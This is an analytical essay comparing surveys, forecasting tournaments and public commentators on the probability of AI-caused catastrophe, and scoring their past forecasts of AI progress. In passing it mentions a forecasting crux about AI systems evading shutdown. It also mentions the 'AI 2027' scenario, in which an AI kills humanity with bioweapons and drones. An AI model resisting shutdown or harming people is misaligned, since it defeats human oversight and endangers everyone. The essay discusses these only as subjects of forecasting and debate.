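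The two averages differ because a minority gave very high numbers. If five researchers answered 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 53%, for example, their median would be 5% and their mean 16.2%. A sceptic will prefer the median, which better describes a typical researcher, while someone warning about AI risk will prefer the mean, which reflects the fact that some researchers are far more worried.

The answer also depended on the wording. Grace and colleagues asked about outcomes as bad as extinction in several ways, and the share of respondents who put the chance at 10% or more ranged from 37.8% to 51.4%. Scott Alexander's statement that over half of AI researchers put the chance that high fits the top of this range. The bottom of the range equally supports the statement that most researchers put the chance below 10%.

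Few respondents were confident pessimists. About 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. About a third of all respondents were therefore optimists who gave such an outcome at least that much chance. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome.

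Researchers' concern predates ChatGPT and the open letters of 2023. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) reports that the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in both 2016 and 2022, although Zhang and colleagues got 2% with a similar question. Between 2016 and 2022, AI went from labelling photographs to passing professional exams, so one would expect the 5% figure to have moved if researchers had been basing it on what current systems could do. For many of them, 5% may be a round number that means "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out".

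AI Impacts surveyed another 1,580 researchers in 2024. The subtitle of its report, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, describes their view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

Other researchers have asked about smaller catastrophes, and people can easily mistake the results for P(doom). *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts, in which panel members give estimates, see the others' answers and revise their own. The panel put the chance of a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030 above 10% for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk. A catastrophe here meant something like more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Hurricane Katrina cost more than $100 billion, so an expert could give a high figure on this question and still think extinction impossible.

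### Objections to the AI Impacts surveys

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, declined an invitation to take part in the 2023 survey after reading the questions. He objected that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. He thought that asking people how likely AI is to destroy humanity already suggests that it might.

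AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which answers criticisms of the method, points out that everyone who completed the survey was asked two questions about outcomes like extinction, drawn from four wordings. The median was 5% for three of the wordings and 10% for the other. This is a good reply to the claim that one badly written question produced the result, but a weaker one to Dietterich, because all four wordings put extinction in the respondent's mind.

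The question about the overall value of the future comes closest to meeting his objection, because it offered good outcomes as well as bad ones. But people who have to divide 100% among a list of options tend to give something to each. Wording can also affect the answers to these surveys a great deal. Grace and colleagues asked in two ways when machines would be able to do everything that people do, and the answers were almost 70 years apart.

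Critics also object that AI Impacts, which runs the surveys, focuses on existential risk and has taken grants from Open Philanthropy, a funder concerned about that risk. This is a reason to read the survey questions carefully, which anyone can do because AI Impacts publishes them in full. A sceptic who thinks the funding distorted the answers should be able to identify the question that caused the distortion.

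The low response rate is a more serious problem. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers, and roughly one in seven took part. About 1,390 of the participants gave 5% or more. The share among everyone invited could therefore be anywhere from about 7%, if none of the people who didn't answer would have given 5% or more, to about 93%, if all of them would have. Neither extreme is believable, but the accuracy of the survey's estimate depends heavily on whether the people who didn't answer resemble those who did.

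The journal version of the paper reports that most of the groups of researchers AI Impacts could compare responded at similar rates, so differences between those groups are less of a concern. Similar rates don't rule out that worried researchers were more willing to answer, because nobody knows how worried the non-respondents were. Dietterich's refusal shows how the framing of the questions could make such a bias worse. If sceptics leave after seeing the questions, the remaining respondents will be more worried than the field as a whole.

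### What researchers say when nobody mentions extinction

A team at University College London (UCL) tried to avoid the framing problem by asking an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, describe how they sent the survey in the summer of 2024 to almost 100,000 authors of recent papers on AI. They kept 4,260 responses, of which 3,718 included an answer to the open question. They then read the answers and sorted them into 51 categories, some of which were:

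| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Loss of jobs | 7.1% |
| The public's misunderstanding of AI | 5.4% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Superintelligent or sentient AI | 2.0% |
| Unspecified fears about safety | 1.6% |
| Nothing | 1.4% |
| Humans losing power or purpose | 1.0% |

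Only 3.4% named existential risk, but that figure depends partly on how narrow the categories are. Adding alignment, superintelligence, general safety and the loss of human power brings the total to as much as 12%, though this counts some people more than once because one answer could go into up to three categories. Combining categories also raises the figures for other worries. For example, nearly a quarter of answers mentioned malicious, mistaken, excessive or uncritical use. However the categories are grouped, most researchers named something other than losing control of AI.

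They were also fairly optimistic about AI. Tech Brew (2025) reported that in the same survey, 54% said AI has more benefits than risks, 33% said the two are about equal and 9% said the risks are greater. It also reported that the survey took place before reasoning models appeared, so the answers concern weaker technology than today's.

More researchers named public misunderstanding of AI as their main worry than named existential risk. One of them complained that people fail to see that current AI is only "a fancy description of various statistical methods". This respondent was making the charge of ignorance, but the survey does not show how much he or she knew about what AI could do. Researchers in companies were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. They may have known something the academics did not, or been defending their employers' products.

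Sceptics who reject the AI Impacts results because few people replied should doubt this survey's results for the same reason. O'Donovan and colleagues give a response rate of 7.6%, which matches the number of people who started the survey, but they analysed responses from about 4% of the people they invited. They also take a position in the debate, criticising AI safety research for prioritising speculative risks and recommending that policymakers work on present harms "rather than speculating on future potential risks". They read the variety of answers as support for the idea that "distance lends enchantment". None of this makes their figures wrong, and the same applies to the views and figures of AI Impacts.

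The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, an article by the same team, answers its title question with "Our survey suggests not". That conclusion goes too far, because respondents could give only one answer. The survey shows that few researchers are *most* worried about extinction, but not how many consider it a lesser worry.

### How one person can give both answers

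The same researcher could have contributed to both the UCL and AI Impacts results, even though they may look contradictory. Suppose a researcher who trains models to read X-rays is 95% sure that people will use AI to spread false news during elections. She also sees a 50% chance that AI will put many radiologists out of work and a 5% chance that it will wipe out humanity.

The same researcher could honestly tell the UCL team that false news worries her most, because she already sees it every day, and tell AI Impacts that the probability of extinction is 5%. The UCL survey would count her among the 96.6% who did not name existential risk, and the AI Impacts survey would count her among the half who gave extinction a probability of 5% or more. If asked, she may well also say that AI's benefits outweigh its risks.

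Suppose an AI researcher sees a 5% chance that AI will kill everyone but is more concerned about false news. Someone who warns about AI might say she has her priorities wrong. About 8 billion people are alive, so a 5% chance that all of them will die amounts to an expected 400 million deaths, far more than false news is likely to cause. A sceptic might say she doesn't really believe the 5% and made it up because a survey asked for a number. To find out who is right, a survey could ask the same people how likely they think extinction is, how concerned they are about each risk, and what they would give up to reduce the risk of extinction, but neither survey did this.

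Some anecdotal evidence suggests that AI researchers may not live in line with what they predict. An academic who attended an AI safety event in October 2026 writes in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) that some researchers expect AI to surpass people at every cognitive task soon enough, "but otherwise seem to live their lives as before". If someone can expect that without changing how they live, the woman who reads X-rays can believe in a 5% chance of extinction and still worry about false news.

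Many researchers seem to combine hope and worry in this way. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Luye Bao and colleagues, in which about 41% saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, compared with 21% of the public. A scientist who sees both typically does not fit well on either side of the public debate, and a journalist could quote them as an optimist or a pessimist.

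### Doubts about present methods

Risk sceptics can also cite a survey of 475 AAAI members, summarised by O'Donovan and colleagues, in which 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Similarly, 27% of Field's smaller sample agreed that existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI, which Field defined as AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists. The safety researchers in that sample were more likely to agree than the academics.

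These doubts are about the first step in the core warning, that developers will build systems that surpass people. If the 76% of AAAI members are right, making today's models bigger will not be enough. But AI companies also change how they train models, as they did with reasoning models, and a respondent could reasonably have counted this as either scaling or something new. Christiano's argument depends on AI systems helping to invent better methods, so it could hold even if present methods reach a limit.

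Researchers can also doubt present methods and still expect AGI eventually. In the UCL survey, 51% of respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed, although the question gave no date and did not define AGI. Those who thought it inevitable were several times as likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry, and much less likely to name hype. Part of the disagreement about danger therefore seems to be about whether AGI will ever exist.

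Asked to choose, 77% of the AAAI members surveyed put designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly. They could have had in mind a biased hiring program as easily as extinction, so the result is little evidence of how many of them would agree with Hubinger or Coxon.

### Company researchers and academics

Nearly all the people in these surveys work with AI, but 77% of the UCL sample worked at universities or research organisations, so probably few of them had used the strongest models before release.

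In August and September 2025, interviewers asked 25 leading researchers about the prospect of AI automating AI research, and 20 considered it one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The academics were more sceptical than the researchers at AI companies that automation would lead to explosive progress. This comparison is rough, because the sample was small and the interviewers picked people for their standing in the field, so the results cannot represent either group. The difference could come from what company researchers see at work, whom they work with, or what sort of person takes a job at an AI company.

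*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* attributes academic AI researchers' reluctance to speculate about the future to the "AI winters" rather than to ignorance. In those periods, researchers had a bad reputation because they had promised too much, and they learned to value solid results over predictions. Academics used to avoid speculation and generally remain rather cautious about it. An academic's refusal to forecast a catastrophe may therefore reflect professional habit more than a judgement that it won't happen.

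The same habit may be getting harder to keep up. According to the essay, it is now very hard to find a concrete task that AI researchers are sure AI won't be able to do soon. This is one person's impression, but if it is right, many of the researchers who doubted current methods a couple of years ago might answer differently now.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 7 November 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, by contrast, researchers disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. Opinion may have shifted, but two surveys with different questions and different respondents can't establish that. Researchers might also support a slowdown because of cyberattacks or lost jobs,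 even if they don't expect extinction, just as some people signed the Pause letter of 2023 without fearing that AI would kill everyone.

### Testing what people know

No survey has measured what people on each side know about current AI capabilities and compared it with how worried they are. Field asked people to rate their own knowledge, mostly of terms from textbooks and the risk literature. Self-ratings are a poor substitute for a test, as METR's trial with experienced programmers showed. The other surveys used a published paper or a job in the field as a sign that someone knew the subject.

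A better survey would ask questions with checkable answers. It could ask how long a programming task the best AI agents can usually finish, whether they still invent facts as often as they did two years ago, and how many of the tasks Epoch AI took from its own work any model completed to the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Respondents would then give their probability of extinction, along with a date and a definition. The survey would have to include people who warn about AI, people who dismiss the warnings, and ordinary researchers, all at about the same time, because the correct answers change within months.

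Such a test would support the charge of ignorance against warners in general if the most worried people did worst, and against sceptics if the least worried did. Separate questions could test whether each side can state the other's best argument, and so whether either is rejecting something it has not understood. Until someone runs such a survey, the nearest substitute is to compare people's forecasts about AI with what later happened.

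## How worried and unworried groups did at forecasting AI progress

Forecasts test knowledge of AI better than self-ratings do, because other people can check them against what happens. For example, if a researcher says there is a 10% chance that AI will win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, others can score her forecast later.

A person can predict how well an AI system will do on a mathematics test next year without knowing whether it will resist being switched off or who will give it access to a power grid. No one can score a forecast of extinction by 2100 in time to use the result, so researchers score people on short-range questions and hope that the skill carries over to long-range ones.

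### The tournament of 2022

The largest attempt to do this is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, with forecasts closing a month before ChatGPT came out. The institute's chief scientist, the psychologist Philip Tetlock, pioneered the study of *superforecasters*, generalists with an accurate record on earlier questions. The tournament included 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. Participants worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and could earn money for persuading others.

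The superforecasters were far less worried than the experts. In the table, a catastrophe kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction means fewer than 5,000 people are left. The experts in each row specialise in the subject of that question.

| Outcome by 2100 | Median superforecaster | Median expert |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
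| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The two groups differed most over AI and least over nuclear war, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. People who gave high risk estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear weapons. Knowledge of AI can't explain that pattern, since knowing how language models work doesn't help much in estimating the risk of nuclear war. Some people may think the world is more fragile than others do.

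The right-hand column is not a reliable guide to what AI researchers in general think. Effective altruism is a movement whose members often worry about AI, and about 42% of the experts had been to one of its meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Roughly half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The superforecasters' reputation is also somewhat stronger than the evidence for it. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (Leech and Yagudin, 2022) reviewed the research and found strong evidence that such forecasters beat the general public, but surprisingly little that they beat specialists.

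Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the worried and unworried groups did not change each other's views much in four months of discussion. They also found that the people most convinced of the danger from AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when their forecasts won't be tested soon.

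That may be right, but the core warning is about machines that do not exist yet, so anyone who accepts it would also give ordinary forecasts for the near future and alarming ones for later. The overestimate of other people's worry is harder to excuse, because it is what one would expect of people who mostly talk to others who agree with them.

Some participants blamed the format. One recalled waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting the reasoning behind the forecast in the meantime. Others thought comment threads were a poor place to change minds, and one described teammates as "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames". The tournament is therefore weak evidence that informed people can't persuade each other about AI.

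### How the forecasts turned out by 2025

By 2025 the institute knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Four of them concerned what AI could do. MATH is a set of competition problems, MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, and QuALITY tests whether a model understands long texts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened:

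| What happened | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI on every question, and the less worried group underestimated it more. If people worried about AI because they overestimated what it could do, the more worried experts should have predicted too much progress, but they predicted too little. The four rows are weaker evidence than they look, though, because three of them are benchmark scores that all rose because language models got better. A forecaster who missed that trend would have been wrong on all three.

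Some questions drew answers from only a few AI experts. In her write-up of the tournament's forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive, Rose Hadshar shows that only five experts gave a probability that Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Their median was 9%, compared with 1% for about 30 superforecasters. Replacing one or two of the experts could have changed their median a good deal.

### Scoring the medal forecast by hand

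The usual way to score a probability is the *Brier score*, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and a lower score is better. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard, so the outcome is 1:

- AI experts: (1 − 0.086)² = 0.914² ≈ 0.835
- Superforecasters: (1 − 0.023)² = 0.977² ≈ 0.955

The experts did better. Still, someone who knew nothing and said 50% would have scored 0.25, far better than either group.

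If AI had not won the medal, the experts would have scored 0.086² ≈ 0.007 and the superforecasters 0.023² ≈ 0.0005, so the superforecasters would have won. On a single question, the group that gave the higher probability wins only if the event happens. The score therefore can't distinguish a group that foresaw the medal from one that gives 8.6% to every surprising event.

Ranking the groups takes many questions. Suppose each group had repeated its forecast for 20 unlikely events and one of them had happened. The experts' scores would add up to 0.835 + 19 × 0.0074 ≈ 0.976 and the superforecasters' to 0.955 + 19 × 0.0005 ≈ 0.965, so the superforecasters would narrowly win with the lower total. If two of the 20 had happened, the experts would win by 1.80 to 1.92. The groups would tie if such events happened 5.45% of the time, halfway between their forecasts.

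### Accuracy across all the questions

Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate over the full set of 38 questions, even though the experts did better on AI. The questions about green technology help explain why. The experts on those questions were climate experts, and like the AI experts, they expected their own technology to advance quickly. It advanced more slowly than they forecast. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, whereas the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. The experts also overestimated, by more than the superforecasters did, how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air.

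Individual participants did no better on average than a formula that extended the existing trend, or one that assumed nothing would change. One AI researcher in Field's survey had dismissed the case for rapid progress because its supporters "extrapolate naively", which is what the first formula does. The institute points out that many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not occur, which favoured both formulas.

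The institute then compared participants' accuracy with their estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Accurate forecasters were neither more nor less worried than inaccurate ones, so neither side can use these results to claim a better forecasting record. The comparison does not show whether accuracy on AI in particular goes with more worry or less, because a participant could score well by being right about other subjects, such as hydrogen and nuclear weapons.

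Other evidence suggests that the two camps have similar expectations for the next few years. A comment on the tournament's announcement quotes its finding of "surprisingly high levels of agreement" on 45 shorter-run indicators between the participants most and least worried about AI. The two groups still drew very different conclusions about the century.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

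To find out why people disagreed so much, the institute ran a smaller project in April and May 2023. It recruited 11 AI-risk sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 worried experts whom staff at Open Philanthropy and other effective altruists had recommended. Open Philanthropy also paid for the project. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it over eight weeks, and the median worried participant spent 31. Participants read background material, talked on video calls and looked for a *crux*, a question whose answer would change their minds.

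*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that the sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics' arguments had little to do with that fall. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying attention to AI after GPT-4.

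Misunderstanding does not explain the gap. Participants could summarise the other side's arguments well, both during the project and in later surveys. This is the best available test of whether the two sides misunderstand each other, as each alleges, and in this group neither did. However, people who volunteer for weeks of discussion are likely to be better informed than people who debate AI on television.

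The two groups disagreed about four matters in particular:

- how long it will take for AI to far surpass people in every relevant field
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction
- whether killing every human would remain difficult even for a very advanced AI
- how well society will respond to the danger

Knowledge of present AI helps most with the first. The third is Marcus's objection, and the fourth is about politics. The institute found that a difference in starting points lay behind all of them. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried participants started from the history of other species, since the arrival of humans wiped out large mammals on most continents. Both starting points are facts about the past, and a better understanding of language models would not show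 which is the right comparison.

Near-term evidence would not change the groups' views much either. One of the best cruxes they found was whether ARC Evals, the evaluation group that became METR, would conclude before 2030 that AI systems could act independently in the outside world, including by avoiding attempts to shut them down. The median pair of participants on this question was 22.7 percentage points apart. The institute expects the answer to narrow that gap by about 5%, to 21.5 points, averaged over the possible answers.

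An average like that can hide a large change of mind. The institute illustrates a fairly informative question with a worried participant who starts at 25% and thinks there is a one-in-five chance of a reassuring result. If it comes, she drops to 6.2%. Otherwise she rises to 29.7%. Weighted by their chances, these must average to her starting estimate (0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25), because she can't expect to change her mind in a particular direction. A sceptic who starts at 1% and has a question of similar value goes up to about 3.4% or down to 0.4%, so he could more than triple his estimate and still be a sceptic.

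The groups' forecasts were much closer when the institute asked about the next thousand years and included harms short of extinction. Sceptics then gave a median of 30%, and worried participants 40%, to AI causing extinction, a major fall in population or very low human well-being. So much of the dispute is about how soon AI could do terrible harm and whether that harm would include human extinction. The medians may hide some disagreement, because sceptics could have been thinking mostly of low well-being and worried participants mostly of mass death.

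The 2100 figures also depend on definitions. The project counted only extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population or economy tiny for a million years. Both groups' estimates might have been higher if it had also counted a permanent loss of control to AI that left billions of people alive.

Many of the sceptics also found their own forecasts of the risk from AI worryingly high. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". When the institute asked participants in the earlier tournament how they would spend an extra $10,000 on reducing existential risks, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share.

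### The dates researchers gave for milestones

The tournament's participants were not the only people whom AI surprised. In 2016 AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers when AI would be able to do various tasks. Enough time has passed to check some of their median answers, though deciding when a machine has met a milestone takes some judgement:

| Task | Date researchers expected | Date AI managed it |
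|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 | Not by 2022 |
| Write simple programs in the language Python | 2024 | 2021 |
| Write a history essay that earns high marks at school | 2026 | 2023 |
| Match the best students in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 2050 | 2025 |

Machine-learning researchers were nearly right about when AI would master poker. Their forecasts were a few years too late for writing and programming, 25 years too late for mathematics, and too early for folding laundry. Brooks had complained in 2017 that outsiders overrated AI because they did not know how hard it is to get anything to work. The researchers also overrated AI when it came to laundry, but they underrated it in mathematics. Each median forecast comes from a few dozen people at most, and the results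 do not separate worried researchers from unworried ones, so they show only that the field as a whole misjudged the pace.

In the same surveys, researchers estimated when machines would outperform people at every task. In 2016 they gave this an even chance of happening by 2061, and in 2022 by 2060. In the 2023 survey, the first since ChatGPT, the date jumped forward to 2047. Researchers in that survey also gave at least an even chance that AI would build a payment website from scratch without help by 2028. Coding agents could do that by the end of 2025.

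### The expert panel since 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* has surveyed the same pool of people regularly since the summer of 2025. According to the institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the 277 experts who answered the second survey were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks. The survey also included 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

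The panel has already underestimated AI in programming. In late 2025 it forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. That was about five years earlier than the median forecast, but a reader pointed out that the model had solved five of 15 problems. Each of the previous leading models had solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. On a test this small, solving a few more problems can raise the score a lot.

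In April and May 2026, panellists forecast the length of software task that AI could complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, as measured by METR. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. Before the survey closed, METR added a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

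In that survey the superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts, having previously expected slower progress. Their median date for AI to complete eight-hour tasks at the same level of reliability was 2028, against 2030 for the experts. If AGI comes before 2100, which both groups thought 80% likely, the superforecasters expected it in 2047 and the experts in 2050. Since the previous summer the superforecasters had also raised their estimate of AI's effect on society by 2040 about twice as much as the experts had. Superforecasters are supposed to be good at revising their views when the evidence changes, and they seem to have done so on AI.

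Not every group has underestimated progress. The AI Futures Project, which Daniel Kokotajlo leads, reviewed a survey in which people forecast AI's progress during 2025. Its *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that their combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care. People who sign up for such a survey probably follow AI more closely than the average economist.

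The institute's own questions can also mislead. Reports of the panel's early results said experts saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* objects that the panellists had answered a different question, about how the panel would later judge the pace of progress. A panellist could be sure that progress will be rapid but doubt that the others will agree. The institute corrected its wording but maintained that the main findings stood.

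### Whether underestimating progress means underestimating the risk

The sceptics of 2022 did know less about where AI was going than the worried experts did, by the small number of forecasts anyone can check. It is tempting to conclude that they also underestimated the danger. That follows only if faster progress makes a catastrophe more likely, and the panel's survey of May and June 2026 asked about exactly this. A catastrophe again meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's probability that AI would cause one:

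| By | If AI progress to 2030 is slow | If it is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work. Experts who foresaw more danger in rapid progress argued that it would leave society less time to adapt. If the risk by 2100 is 10% with rapid progress and 2% with slow progress, someone who thinks there is a 25% chance of rapid progress and a 75% chance of slow progress should estimate the overall risk at 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2 = 4%. If she reverses those chances, her estimate rises to 8%. This calculation ignores anything between the two scenarios. Misjudging the speed of AI progress can therefore double a person's estimate, but it can't raise it from the sceptics' 0.12% to the worried group's 20%.

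A sceptic who learns that AI is improving faster than he thought has reason for more hope as well as more fear. In the panel's June and July survey, the median expert thought rapid progress would raise American life expectancy to 95 by 2100, compared with 85 if progress was slow. The median expert also thought rapid progress would cut deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 from 1.65 million to 500,000, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

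Between AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which AI researchers expected machines to outperform people at everything moved 13 years earlier, while their median estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI stayed at about 5%.

After the 2022 tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that AGI would arrive by 2070, which removes much of the disagreement about speed. On that assumption, the median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 1% among superforecasters and 6% among AI experts. Sceptics who had been wrong about every benchmark could correct their forecasts of AI progress and still put the risk at a sixth of the experts' figure, because they expected people to stay in control of AGI, or at least to survive it.

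## What individual commentators predicted about AI, and what happened

The tournament and the surveys measured groups, but individuals accuse each other of ignorance in public. Many of them have been making claims about AI for ten years or more, which anyone can look up.

### How to judge a record

A claim is worth scoring if it has a date, if events could prove it wrong, and if the person made it in the words attributed to them. People have mocked the title of Marcus's March 2022 essay, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", ever since it appeared, but the title alone can't be scored because it gives no date by which progress should have stopped.

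*Hurtling through 2026* (2026) shows a better way to make predictions. It covers five subjects, including video games and mathematics. For each, it names one task that it gives AI about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and a harder one with about a 20% chance. If those percentages are right, AI should manage about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones. A very different result would suggest that the forecasts were too bold or too cautious.

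Hardly anyone in the public debate makes forecasts like that. Instead, other people, usually opponents looking for mistakes, go through their old statements. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records "the loudest public predictions about AI". By September it had settled five of them, and only one, a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad, had come true. The other four had overestimated AI, as loud forecasts by company heads tend to do, so the site's 20% success rate can't be applied to everyone who follows AI. Someone who collected professors' remarks about what chatbots would never do would find underestimates.

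Being wrong about capabilities also doesn't make someone wrong about the risk. In a 2022 email discussion, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter was more struck by GPT-3's blunders than by its abilities, but said he was terrified of how powerful such systems would become.

### The exchange between Pinker and Alexander

On 20 September 2026, twelve days after Coxon resigned, Scott Alexander wrote on X that Steven Pinker had "done enough calling us paranoid and preposterous" and offered to debate him anywhere, at any time. He also accused Pinker of saying, or promoting others who said, that people who warn about AI fear it because they are male, or cannot be trusted because they live unconventional lives.

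Pinker replied on 26 September with an open letter. He compared the challenge to a duel and said he would fire into the ground. He wrote that formal debates with an audience vote are "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool" because they reward put-downs and depend on who is in the room. He apologised for any offence, denied ever criticising Alexander publicly, and suggested that bets should be about verifiable predictions.

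Alexander replied to Pinker's letter on 6 October in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026). He agreed that live debates are a bad way to find the truth, but called Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable". He then responded to four arguments from the letter. The first was that intelligence is not a single quantity. Alexander replied that at each stage of AI's development, Pinker had seemed to think it implausible that AI would become more intelligent than it already was, and gave examples from 2019, 2022 and 2023.

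The 2019 example is a picture of something Pinker wrote around the time of GPT-2. Alexander does not link to the original, so readers can't see its context, which makes the example weak evidence.

The 2022 example comes from *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022), a debate on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog. Alexander had argued that larger models would stop making the silly mistakes that Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis kept finding in smaller ones. Pinker wrote "Perhaps, though I doubt it" about whether each new GPT would avoid the blunders of the one before. He thought that enormous amounts of training text could at best make up for lacking a model of the world. Alexander reports this fairly, and Pinker was wrong about the examples they were discussing. GPT-3 had struggled to count the trophies on a table after someone put down two and then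 another one, while GPT-4 could do it easily.

Pinker also wrote in the same essay that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or write an article or a legal brief, except to show that it could produce an imitation. He attributed this to the program's inability to represent what people intend. ChatGPT came out five months later, and people were soon using it for all three. This remark has held up worse, though Alexander doesn't mention it.

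The 2023 example is the weakest of those readers can check. In Harvard Gazette's *Will ChatGPT supplant us as writers, thinkers?* (2023), Pinker described asking ChatGPT whether Mabel was alive at noon if she was alive at 9 a.m. and at 5 p.m. ChatGPT answered that nobody had specified this. The interviewer then asked what would happen if such systems got better, perhaps exponentially. Alexander quotes Pinker's reply, "I doubt it will improve exponentially", without the words that follow, "but it will improve". Pinker also said in the interview that human feedback would make the blunders rarer but not eliminate them.

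AI did improve exponentially by at least one measure, as the length of the programming tasks that agents could complete kept doubling. But Pinker expected some progress. In 2022 he wrote that there would be no superintelligence, "just better and better gadgets". So Alexander is wrong that Pinker expected language models to stay as they were, though he is right that Pinker repeatedly underestimated them. Pinker himself admitted in both years that the models had done things he would not have guessed they could.

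Pinker published a much longer essay on 23 November. It opens with a scene from "AI 2027", a scenario that Alexander wrote with Daniel Kokotajlo and others, in which an AI releases biological weapons and drones kill the survivors. In the passage Pinker quotes, the killing happens in mid-2030. But he then mentions that 2027 was the authors' most likely year when they published the scenario, and that 2027 is "about six weeks from now", so a hurried reader would think that they expected extinction the following year. They had picked 2027 as the most likely year for AI to overtake people. The scenario also has a second ending in which humanity survives.

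### Which of Pinker's arguments survive his errors

Pinker's record matters for his arguments only where they depend on what AI can do.

Pinker has argued since at least 2022 that intelligence is a set of mechanisms for reaching particular goals in particular environments. He concludes that there are "as many intelligences as there are goals and environments", and that it makes no sense to imagine one quantity that rises from mice to people to omniscient machines. Aaronson asked him to imagine an AI that thinks whatever Einstein would have thought, a thousand times faster. Aaronson argued that most people would call such an AI superintelligent, even without a definition. Pinker replied that Einstein himself was not brilliant in many areas, and gave quantum physics and Einstein's call for a world government as examples.

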